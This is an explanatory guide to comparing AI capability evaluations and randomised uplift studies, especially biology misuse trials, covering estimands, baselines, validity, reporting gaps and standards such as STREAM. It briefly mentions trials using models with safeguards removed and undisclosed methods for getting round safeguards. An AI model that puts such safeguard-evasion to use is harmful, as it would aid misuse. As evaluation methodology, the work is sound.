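# Comparing AI capability and uplift evaluations that use different proxies, baselines and outcomes

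## What these evaluations measure and why their results differ

AI evaluations test what artificial intelligence systems can do, how safely they do it, and what changes for the people who use them. Developers, government institutes and university groups run these tests and use the results to decide when to release a model and which safeguards to attach. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, that laws in New York and California call for public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have voluntarily tied risk thresholds to test results. People who have to act on this evidence usually have several studies with conflicting results, run by different teams on different tasks and with different participants.

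Two studies from February 2026 got different results when they tested whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) help novices with biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and reported that those with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, and found no significant difference in how many completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2% with LLMs and 6.6% with the internet alone). Both studies used models from the middle of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

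In their September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) compare the two results and suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A few paragraphs later, they warn against directly comparing estimates from studies this different. Each statement is reasonable, although the first makes the kind of comparison that the second warns against. The warning is a good default, but people with decisions to make will compare the numbers anyway, and they need a way to tell which comparisons are valid.

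### Two families of evidence

A capability evaluation measures how well an AI system performs a fixed set of tasks by itself. Suppose a team writes 200 questions about faults in household refrigerators, and a model answers 124 of them (62%) correctly, while working repair technicians average 45%. The test involves no repairs, so the model's result shows only how well it answers those 200 questions.

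An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that compares people with and without access to an AI system. Uplift is how much this access changes what people achieve, relative to a stated alternative. Suppose a second team recruits 120 adults who have never repaired an appliance and gives each of them a broken refrigerator and a day to fix it. The team randomly assigns 60 people to a group that may search the web and the other 60 to a group that may also use the model. By evening, 18 people in the web-only group (30%) and 24 in the group with the model (40%) have a working refrigerator.

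The model's 62% does not predict that gap of ten percentage points. A novice may not know what to ask, may distrust a correct answer, or may understand the answer and still strip the thread on a valve. But as Zhang and colleagues note, a person can also question several models for hours and refine a plan along the way, so a test that gives the model one attempt at each question may understate what people achieve with its help.

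Even among capability evaluations, a higher score can mean different things. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, distinguishes a score that averages performance over the questions from one that estimates mastery of a set of skills the researchers have named in advance, and warns that the two measure different constructs and are not directly comparable.

The word "uplift" can be misleading because it suggests improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these studies find that AI access does not raise performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label and prefers "treatment effect". It also notes that organisations use the word loosely. OpenAI has applied it to changes between model versions, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors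 carrying out harmful tasks. The term is probably too well established to drop, so it is safest to read it as an effect that can be positive, zero or negative.

The coin toss in the second example keeps people's traits from influencing which tools they get. Had the 120 people chosen their own tools, those who picked the AI might have been handier or more confident, and their refrigerators might have been running by evening without it. With random assignment, the groups differ on average only in access to the AI, and are alike even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Chance can still put more handy people in one group, but we can calculate how often chance would produce a gap of a given size. In the example, it would produce a gap of ten points or more, in either direction, about one time in three, so the trial is weak evidence that the model helped.

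When the gap between groups is too large for chance to explain, randomisation gives grounds for saying that AI access caused it. Randomisation doesn't show that a refrigerator is the right thing to test people on, or that the 120 volunteers are representative of anyone else. The guidelines paper calls a sound estimate of an effect on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question".

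### Construct, proxy, control condition and baseline

A construct is the ability or risk that a study is meant to assess, which nobody can observe directly. For the refrigerator teams, it might be how much the model helps untrained people with household repairs. A proxy is the task, score or population that researchers measure instead. The 200 questions and the single broken refrigerator are both proxies. People can be proxies too. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers interested in malicious or highly capable attackers cannot recruit them, so they use students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and constraints are different.

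Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. The first is the background concept, here "helps with repairs" in all the senses people give it. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition such as the share of common faults that an untrained adult can fix within a day. The third is the measurement instrument, which here is a particular refrigerator, its fault and the rule for calling it repaired. The fourth is the individual measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Two teams can therefore both say that they study "biological uplift", mean different things by it, and never find out, because neither wrote the definition down.

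Many papers use "baseline" for any point of comparison, but Paskov and colleagues distinguish a baseline from a control condition. A control condition is the comparison group that researchers use to identify the causal effect within one study, such as the 60 people with web search only. A baseline is a reference point for interpreting or comparing results across studies or over time, such as the technicians' 45%.

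Random assignment makes the people with AI comparable to the control group, but not to the technicians, who may have had ten minutes per question and no particular reason to try hard. "Novices with AI beat experts" is therefore a weaker claim than "novices with AI beat novices without it", because any difference in circumstances between the novices and the experts could also affect the result. Baselines also shift as AI tools spread through everyday software and change how people ordinarily work. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point creeps upward and hides a large change in absolute capability.

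### Four kinds of validity

A study is valid for a given conclusion if it supports that conclusion, and it can fail to do so in several separate ways. The guidelines paper takes four kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure supports conclusions about the construct it stands for. A trial of AI writing help has low construct validity if it scores "quality" by word count or grammar, because chatbots easily produce long, grammatical text and the score rises whether or not the writing improves. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 conference articles on LLM benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on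 red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), applying the same procedure to every model is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if one model had seen the 200 refrigerator questions in its training data and another had not, the questions would measure memory in the first model and diagnosis in the second.

Internal validity concerns whether access to AI caused the difference that the study observed. Contamination, where people in the control condition use AI anyway, can undermine it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in a drug trial. A patient in a drug trial's control group probably has no way to obtain the drug, but using a chatbot takes about as much effort as making a phone call. If the AI does help, contamination makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect.

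External validity concerns whether an effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. Even a flawless trial of a model from June 2025 may not predict the effect of a model from 2026, or of the same model used by people with another year's practice. This problem is worse for uplift studies than for capability evaluations, because an uplift study of a new model needs a new group of participants, while a laboratory can run an existing set of questions on the model in an afternoon.

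Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which a study's data support the claim that an effect exists, and the size and certainty claimed for it. Problems with it usually arise in small trials. If AI access truly raises scores by 0.4 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread), a trial with 30 people in each group would detect the gain only about a third of the time at the conventional 5% significance threshold. The rest of the time it would find "no significant difference", which readers may mistake for evidence that AI did not help. Paskov and colleagues leave this fourth kind of validity out of their analysis because the practitioners' problems concerned defining, identifying and generalising effects, not statistical estimation, but anyone comparing published estimates has to consider it.

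Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. For example, perfect randomisation does not fix a bad outcome measure, nor does an excellent outcome measure help if half the control group was using a chatbot.

### One true effect, two published results

Two further hypothetical refrigerator trials use the same model, the same sort of novices, web search as the control condition and 80 people per group. In both, the model raises each person's repair skill by half a standard deviation. The trials differ only in the fault to be repaired. The first team picks an easy fault, which half of the people can fix without AI, and the second picks a hard one, which one person in twenty can fix without AI. If skill follows a bell curve and luck plays no part, the results are as follows.

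| | Easy fault | Hard fault |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Success with AI | 55 of 80 (69%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 19 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |
| Rate with AI divided by rate without | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference | about 2% | about 16% |

The first team reports a significant gain of 19 percentage points. The second can accurately report either "no significant difference" or "2.5 times as likely to succeed". The difference in success rates is larger for the easy fault, but the ratio is larger for the hard one. This is because a fixed gain in skill moves many people past a threshold near the middle of the skill distribution but only a few past one at the far upper end, although those few are a large addition to the very small number already past it.

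Published results can also disagree because the true effects differ. If the second team had let its control group telephone a technician, the model would have had less to add. If it had recruited appliance engineers or tested a newer model, the effect might have been larger or smaller. Converting the results to a common scale would not remove real differences like these, nor should it. Comparing studies is mostly a matter of working out whether they disagree because of how the teams measured and reported the effect or because the AI's effect was different. The two results of February 2026 could differ for either reason, or for both.

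### The order of the checks

The sequence matters, because arithmetic at a late stage will not repair a mistake from an early one. An average of two studies with different control conditions may look precise and still answer no question that anyone asked. A workable order is:

1. State the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand: the exact effect to estimate, for whom, of which system, against what, on which outcome and over what time.
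2. Collect the studies and record what they leave out.
3. Check what each study compared AI access with.
4. Check what each study counted as success.
5. Put the effects on a common scale, so that nobody sets a ratio beside a difference.
6. Judge how well each proxy stands for the real task.
7. Allow for measurement error and small samples.
8. Where the question involves capability scores from different tests, link the tests before comparing the scores.
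9. Pool the studies, or decide not to.
10. Apply the estimate to the decision at hand, for instance whether a model has crossed a developer's safety threshold.

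## State exactly which effect is to be estimated

Before comparing two uplift studies, we need to know which effect each one set out to estimate. We can't infer this from the word "uplift" alone. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, leading AI organisations define it in ways that contradict one another. Their own texts differ less than that suggests, but the organisations still disagree about which tasks count and whether the effect can be negative.

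### Competing definitions of uplift

RAND, a research institute, gives advice on testing general-purpose AI in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). According to the guidelines paper, this advice counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access as uplift. Paskov, who also led the RAND paper, and colleagues write more neutrally of how far AI "shifts" performance relative to a counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise), so a fall counts as well as a rise.

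The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, did focus on bad actors, but its definition also includes a comparison with "existing tools such as internet search", which the guidelines paper leaves out. In a later account of its first year, the Institute referred instead to "representative users", such as novices or computer science undergraduates, who are people it can recruit rather than the people it worries about.

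The Institute didn't always apply its own definition. The 2024 document reports that LLMs may make novices more capable of cyberattacks, based on a project with the security firm Trail of Bits. In that project, experts split an attack into tasks and scored LLMs against expert performance on each one. No comparison group worked without an LLM, so the project was closer to a capability evaluation than to an uplift study.

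According to the guidelines paper, Anthropic uses "uplift" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without defining it methodologically. Anthropic is more specific in practice, arguing on its Frontier Red Team page that AI should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports "some amount of uplift to novices" relative to other participants in a small controlled study.

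OpenAI's use of "uplift" for changes between model versions is the real exception. Yet *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has also promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats. This phrase describes uplift without using the word, so anyone searching OpenAI's documents for "uplift" would miss it.

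Most of these definitions compare AI with the tools people already have, but they differ on whether uplift must involve harm. Vaccaro and colleagues define "harmful capability uplift" as the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), covers a user's ability to carry out tasks of any kind. A reviewer who adopts the narrower definition will exclude even well-designed trials on programming or customer service.

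Even counts of existing uplift studies differ. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including OpenAI and Meta. Vaccaro and colleagues include evaluations by both OpenAI and Meta among existing uplift studies, although they criticise the quality of the work. The two lists may cover different periods or apply different standards.

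### The parts of a target quantity

Researchers don't need to agree on what "uplift" means if each study states exactly which effect it estimates. The guidelines paper suggests testing a published claim by rewriting it as one sentence that names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the alternative to that access, the outcome, the size of the change and its uncertainty, and the study period. A claim that cannot be rewritten this way usually goes further than its study supports.

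A form with six entries works well for comparing studies. The entries are the population, the AI system and its safeguards, the alternative, the outcome, the time allowed and the summary measure. Researchers should fill in the form before they see any data, because otherwise they can try several versions of the effect and report the one that looks best.

The population entry should be more specific than "novices". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 as designed for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Such people may know far more than someone who last studied biology at school. The entry should also record experience with AI, since two people with the same knowledge of biology may get very different help from the same chatbot.

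The entry for the AI system should give the model's version, its tools and whether its safeguards were active. In the trial that the Future of Life Institute lists, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and Anthropic gave the assisted group a version of Claude without safeguards. The result therefore applies to someone who has got past the safeguards, and an ordinary customer might get much less help. In long studies, a provider can also change the model while the trial is running. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that what was nominally the same model had begun refusing more requests. If everyone in the AI group gets the change at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be sound, but it estimates the effect of a changing service rather than one fixed model.

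The effect of offering people a model also differs from the effect of using it. The ten-point gap in the refrigerator trial described earlier is the effect of offering access, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose only half of the group with access ever opened the model. If the offer made no difference to those who ignored it, and nobody in the control group used AI, the effect on those who used it was 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20 points. The 10-point effect is the right one for predicting what happens when a company makes a model available, while the 20-point effect describes what the model does for people who use it. If one study reported the first and another reported the second, they would seem to disagree even though their findings were consistent.

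Time allowed should include both the time people have to learn the tool and the time they have to do the task. The summary measure should also be specified, whether it is an average score, a difference in success rates, a ratio, or a measure of how the most successful users performed. Vaccaro and colleagues note that research on harmless tasks usually looks for average improvements among typical users, while misuse research focuses on the worst case, a determined bad actor. An average near zero can hide a large gain for a few people, and in misuse research those few may be the ones who matter. The alternative and the outcome need separate checks because each raises its own problems.

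### One vague claim, two experiments

Suppose a developer announces that "the model gives novices significant uplift" in biology. Here are two reasonable readings of that claim.

| Part of the target quantity | Planning with the public model | Laboratory work with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with no biology beyond school | Science graduates with no laboratory experience |
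| AI system and safeguards | The public version, which refuses some requests | The same model with its safeguards removed |
| Alternative | Web search | Web search |
| Outcome | Experts' score for a written plan of a harmless project | Completion of a set of harmless laboratory tasks |
| Time allowed | Two days | Eight weeks |
| Summary measure | Difference in average score | Ratio of success rates |

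These readings need different experiments. Researchers would need about 130 people for two days to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation in the planning score, at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would need about 870 people for eight weeks to have the same chance of detecting a rise in the laboratory success rate from 5% to 10%.

We also could not infer one experiment's result from the other's. The model might help people write excellent plans that they cannot carry out. Or the public version might refuse most of the planning questions, while the unrestricted version is useful for teaching laboratory work. The developer's claim could therefore be true on either reading and false on the other.

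The word "significant" can also cause confusion, because it can mean either that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result or that the effect is large enough to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing a study around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. A doubling of the laboratory success rate could be statistically significant but much smaller than that. The developer should therefore say in advance how large an effect would matter, and why.

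### Today's users, practised users and the best possible use

People also confuse questions about different levels of skill with AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often measure how well people use AI for a task now, when the safety question is how well they would perform with the same model after several years of practice with AI. A third question is what the model could do if it were used as well as possible. In the refrigerator trial, 40% of the novices with the model succeeded. People with a year's practice might reach 55% with the same model, and a specialist who connects it to sensors inside the refrigerator might reach 90%. The trial measured only the novices' rate.

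An ordinary uplift study estimates what today's users achieve, even if they never try some ways of using the model. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, everyone received four hours of training on LLMs, yet 40% of the participants with LLM access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The trial shows how those people used the tools at the time, which is a poor guide to what they would do once they were in the habit of photographing problems. Another practitioner in the interviews expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to gain little at first, but perhaps to succeed at the same task after six months of learning.

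Researchers could estimate the effect on practised users by training participants for months, or by recruiting experienced users and randomly assigning access among them. Comparing experienced and inexperienced people within an existing trial is much cheaper, but it does not isolate the effect of practice, because experience was not randomly assigned. Repeating the trial a few years later would not isolate it either, because the control group's tools would also have changed.

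Estimating the effect of the best possible use requires finding the most the model can do, and a random sample of ordinary users helps little with that. Vaccaro and colleagues list several things that could raise what people achieve, including training, extra software and tools, more computation for each answer, and fine-tuning (further training of the model on specialised material). They also recommend testing the AI alone, to check whether people in the assisted group add anything to the model's output or merely pass it on. If a skilled team using every available technique succeeds, the model can do at least that much. A failure is weaker evidence of what the model can't do, since someone may soon find a better technique.

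### Whether novices or trained people matter more

People in misuse research also disagree about which population to study. Some argue that studies should focus on novices because there are so many of them. Others argue that trained people will benefit from a dangerous capability earlier and that their gains matter more.

Uplift depends on how many people try, multiplied by how much the model raises each person's chance of success. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing if they had the means. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, and its 200,000 biology PhDs would include 0.2 of them on average. If the model raises a novice's chance of success by 1 in 100,000 and a PhD's by 2 in 100, the expected number of extra successful attacks is roughly equal for the two groups, at 0.003 from novices and 0.004 from PhDs. If it instead raises a novice's chance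 by 1 in 10,000, the novices' total is 0.03, more than seven times the PhDs' total.

So the answer depends on gains too small for a trial to measure. If the gain is one in 10,000, researchers would need to give the model to 10,000 novices to expect one extra success. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause harm, that people act alone, and that each success does equal damage. Those who stress expert uplift reply that an expert's attack could do far more damage, and that history gives little reason to dismiss trained attackers. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. These cases show that trained attackers exist, but such cases are too few to establish a rate.

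The other main argument for studying trained people is that they should be able to use a new capability before novices can, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. By the time a novice can complete a whole project with AI, it may have been helping trained people past particular obstacles for months or years. A safety threshold based on novices' success would then be triggered late.

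This is plausible for difficult work, but it will not hold for every task. A model that provides only textbook knowledge may help a novice but add nothing for a professional who already has that knowledge. Some experts also have the laboratory access they need, so AI may add little to what they can already do. Even if trained people benefit first, novices could still account for most of the eventual harm, so an early warning does not measure total risk.

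People between novices and experts may have the most to gain, such as someone with a biology degree who can do most of a project but is stuck on one part. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* advises developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, which is a concern about novices. It also recommends measuring "key bottleneck tasks", where a small amount of help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. Such help is most useful to people who can already manage the rest. I would start with this partly trained group for an early warning, but an estimate of total risk needs to include novices as well.

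Novices are much easier to study, which may partly explain why they get so much attention. Researchers can exclude anyone with more than a few weeks of laboratory experience and recruit a fairly uniform group, whereas a group of experts may range from three years of experience to thirty. Randomisation still works with a varied group if it is large enough. In a smaller study, each expert can do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half of them using AI first. This crossover design compares each expert with themselves, so differences in experience matter less. However, the two tasks must be equally difficult, and experts who use AI first may learn things that help them work without it later, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

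## Collect the studies and record what they leave out

Once the target quantity is written down, the next step is to find every study that might estimate it. Some uplift studies appear in journals or as preprints. Others take up a page or two of a system card (also called a model card or model report), the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. Some are never made public.

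### Where to search

Keyword searches work badly for this subject. People who test chatbots in law schools or mathematics classes have little reason to call their work an uplift study. Paskov and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles from January 2023 to June 2025 that contained "human uplift" or "randomized controlled trial" together with a phrase such as "access to ChatGPT". They found 106 articles, and only 10 were experiments comparing people with and without an LLM. They knew their phrases missed relevant studies, but broader terms returned too many results to manage. Pairing "randomized controlled trial" with "LLM" returned close to 4,000 results, and pairing it with "AI" returned nearly 28,000.

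To find further studies, the team asked two senior colleagues to list the trials they knew of, and each person interviewed suggested one or two others to contact. A reviewer can do the same, and should also read every relevant developer's system cards. Outside evaluators' websites are worth checking too. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods, while evaluators such as METR and Irregular sometimes publish more themselves. Public registries, where researchers record their plans before collecting data, can reveal trials that started but never reported a result.

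Shared databases save time but are incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system for summarising published LLM evaluations. The system relies on a repository that volunteers fill, and the paper warns that the results people contribute may differ systematically from those they don't contribute. The reviewer should record the search terms, sources and date so that someone else can repeat the search.

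### Choose the inclusion rules before seeing results

Suppose a reviewer finds five refrigerator trials in which AI access changed the success rate by +19, +12, +10, +2 and −3 percentage points, an average of 8. After seeing these results, the reviewer then drops the last two trials as too short because they gave people only half a day, which raises the average to almost 14. A minimum length may be a sensible rule, but nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have thought of it if the two short trials had shown the largest gains.

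Reviewers should write their inclusion rules before collecting studies and publish them with a date. The rules should refer to a study's design, never to its result. Paskov and colleagues included only experiments in which some people had direct access to an LLM and others had none. They excluded surveys, comparisons of people alone with AI alone, and experiments that only showed people text an LLM had already written. A reviewer estimating a different quantity might include that last kind.

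The same trial may appear in a system card, a preprint and a journal article, sometimes with different numbers, so the reviewer should count it once and keep all the versions together. The reviewer should also list trials that meet the inclusion rules but report no usable result, and mark them as such, because leaving them out would make the evidence look more complete than it is.

### The extraction form

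An extraction form is a fixed list of facts to copy from every study. Two people should fill it in separately and then compare their answers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did this for most of the evaluations they examined in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, then sent their summaries to the companies' safety teams for objections. That last step is worth copying because a developer may supply a missing number if asked.

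The form below has ten entries. An "arm" is one of the groups in a trial.

| Entry | What to copy | What fails if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Exact versions, dates of use, changes during the trial | Assigning the effect to a particular system, or comparing it with newer ones |
| Safeguards | On, off or bypassed, and how often the model refused | Telling a weak model from one that refused to help |
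| Participants | Recruitment, subject knowledge, AI experience before the trial | Matching the study to the target population |
| Time allowed | Hours of training and hours on the task | Comparing results from short and long trials |
| Tools in each arm | Everything each group could use, and any rule-breaking | Saying what the effect is relative to |
| Outcome | The task, scoring rule, answer format, lowest and highest possible score | Interpreting a ratio, or seeing whether scores hit a ceiling |
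| Grader | Who or what graded, whether they knew each person's group, how well graders agreed | Allowing for measurement error or biased grading |
| Numbers per arm | People assigned, finishing and analysed, and successes | Calculating the uncertainty, or weighting the study in an average |
| Spread of scores | Standard deviation in each arm | Calculating a standardised mean difference |
| Departures from plan | The original plan, and any changed outcomes or exclusions | Telling a planned result from the best of many |

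When a study leaves out a detail, the entry should read "not reported" rather than "none", because a study that doesn't mention changes to the model may have had several.

If a report gives success rates of 40% and 30% without the number of people in each arm, we can't tell how strong the evidence for a difference is. The same gap was weak evidence in the refrigerator trial, which had 60 people in each arm, but with 600 in each, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than one time in a thousand. Leaving out dropouts causes a similar problem. If 24 of the 60 people assigned to the AI succeed and 12 others leave early, the success rate is 40% of those assigned but 50% of those who stayed.

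We can sometimes calculate a missing number from others in the report. Suppose a trial with 40 people per arm reports average planning scores of 62 with AI and 54 without, but omits the standard deviation. The standardised mean difference would be 0.8 if the standard deviation were 10, but 0.32 if it were 25. If the report also gives an exact p-value of 0.03 from an ordinary t-test, the 8-point gap must equal about 2.21 standard errors. One standard error is then about 3.6 points, the standard deviation is about 16, and the standardised mean difference is about 0.5. If the report gives only "p < 0.05", we can conclude only that the standardised mean difference is at least about 0.45.

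A test's answer format can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When the test's designers used their own harder format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reviewer who recorded only the test's name and OpenAI's scores would conclude that o3 had not improved on o1.

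### How much is missing

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 uplift studies. Nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect the other three, about one in five, to be published, because of security or commercial concerns. The true share is probably higher, because only 16 of the 53 experts the team approached agreed to talk, and only one of them worked at an AI company.

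The Future of Life Institute's count of one developer in seven is a poor estimate of how many had run uplift studies. Paskov and colleagues found signs of such studies in system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, and Epoch AI mentions a trial by Meta. The Institute's count is also more than a year old and predates both biology trials from February 2026.

Published work also leaves out a lot. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise. Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, to compare three model reports from spring 2025, which they picked because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least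 one report, but no report met the other seven. None gave an example question or a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model. Reporting also varied between companies and between tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro never met more than 5 of 19.

Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate LLMs. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models (which can work through a problem at length before answering) said whether reasoning was switched on. The missing dates affected the main estimate. Across 12,668 papers, many with estimated dates, the typical model scored 10.45 points below the best one available on an index that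 combines many tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.52 points. Careful authors may also test newer models, or the estimated dates may have been too late, but it is hard to tell without the real dates.

Researchers also disagree about whether reporting is improving. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites analyses that found reporting quality declined, but Reed and colleagues have the impression that model reports have become more detailed.

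Missing studies can bias an average in either direction. Researchers may not bother to publish a trial that found no effect, which would make the published average too high. A developer or government may withhold a trial because the model helped people a great deal, which would make the average too low. Statistical tests for missing studies can easily fail to detect the gap when both kinds of trial are missing.

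### Security, commercial interest or habit

Security justifies some of the gaps. A team that asks people to plan a biological attack cannot publish the best plans, and even a list of the steps where the model helped most could help an attacker. But Epoch AI doubts that security explains all of the gaps, because developers also omit details that look harmless. For example, Epoch AI could not find the range of possible scores for Anthropic's planning trial.

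The other common explanation is commercial. As Epoch AI notes, a developer that finds a serious risk may have to add safeguards, so it has a reason to do little testing or report few results. Its methods for getting the best performance from a model may also be valuable to competitors.

We can partly separate these explanations by comparing companies. On the virology test, Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores but not confidence intervals. If one company could safely publish a type of number, security is a weak reason for another to withhold it. Commercial interest might explain why Google DeepMind left out the expert scores, since they would have shown Gemini 2.5 Pro beating experts on three of six tests and roughly matching them on the rest. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic left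 out confidence intervals.

A large share of the omissions are probably due to habit and haste. Hardly anyone gains by hiding the date of an academic test, yet four papers in five omit it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers' staff write up their evaluations under intense time pressure. Omissions of this kind are easier to fix with a checklist than deliberate ones.

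Researchers could publish most of the extraction form even when the subject is dangerous. The numbers per arm, the spread and range of scores, the time allowed, the participants' background, the graders' qualifications and any departures from plan would be of almost no use to an attacker. Researchers could also publish an example task with the sensitive words removed. For details that must stay secret, such as the full grading rubric or the methods used to get round safeguards, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also favour giving different readers different levels of detail. Outside researchers can sometimes secure a contractual right to publish, depending on how much the developer needs them.

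### What the reporting standards require

Medicine has the oldest standards. CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items for trials of clinical AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the added items cover matters such as the algorithm's version, the origin of its training data and how people work with it. They were written for medical settings and for systems that stay the same throughout the trial, but researchers often can't guarantee that a commercial chatbot won't change.

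STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports. Its 28 criteria deal with the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, how the testers got the model to perform, the results, the human or other comparison, and the conclusions drawn. Each criterion has a minimum version that earns half a point and a full version that earns one. To earn the half point for test size, for example, a report must state how many questions the model answered. If the questions came from a longer test, the full point also requires the report to give that test's length and explain how the developer chose them. Only information in the model report itself counts.

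STREAM does not cover uplift studies, although an appendix provisionally recommends reporting how the study defined a "novice", what AI training participants received, how the researchers discouraged cheating, and which effects the sample was too small to detect. A non-medical uplift trial in a system card therefore falls outside both STREAM and CONSORT-AI.

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. Under these guidelines, researchers register a plan in advance, explain any departures from it, measure participants' AI experience before assigning them to groups, and hide group assignments from graders. They also report the numbers needed for pooling, including averages, standard deviations, participants per arm and exact p-values. These requirements closely match the extraction form, but nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines improves a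 study. The paper acknowledges that some teams will find them demanding.

For capability evaluations outside these areas, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers the model version, settings and tools used in the test.

A complete report can still describe a bad study. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the evaluations in it are highly flawed, and *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present high completeness scores as proof of quality. Reviewers should therefore record completeness and quality separately. For example, a team that discloses that half its control group used a chatbot has reported its trial properly, but its estimate of the AI's effect is still unreliable.

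## Check what each study compared AI access with

An uplift figure compares people's score with AI to a baseline score, but reports tend to emphasise only the first. The baseline may come from novices with a search engine, from professionals, or from the model working by itself. Some studies report all three, so the same score with AI can look like a huge gain or no gain, depending on which baseline it is compared with.

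### One score, three comparators

Zhang and colleagues, for example, recruited two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments for their trial. The first group was ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, who spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. They switched between working with and without LLMs from one task to the next, so each person served as their own comparison. The second group was 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program in Python. The team randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most completed a single long task.

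Fixed alternation is weaker than random assignment because people can work out which condition comes next. It also has the carry-over problem of other crossover designs.

The tasks came from eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Time limit per task | Tasks | Participants per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | A multi-step design exercise | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming for biology | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
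| World Class Biology | Research skills | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
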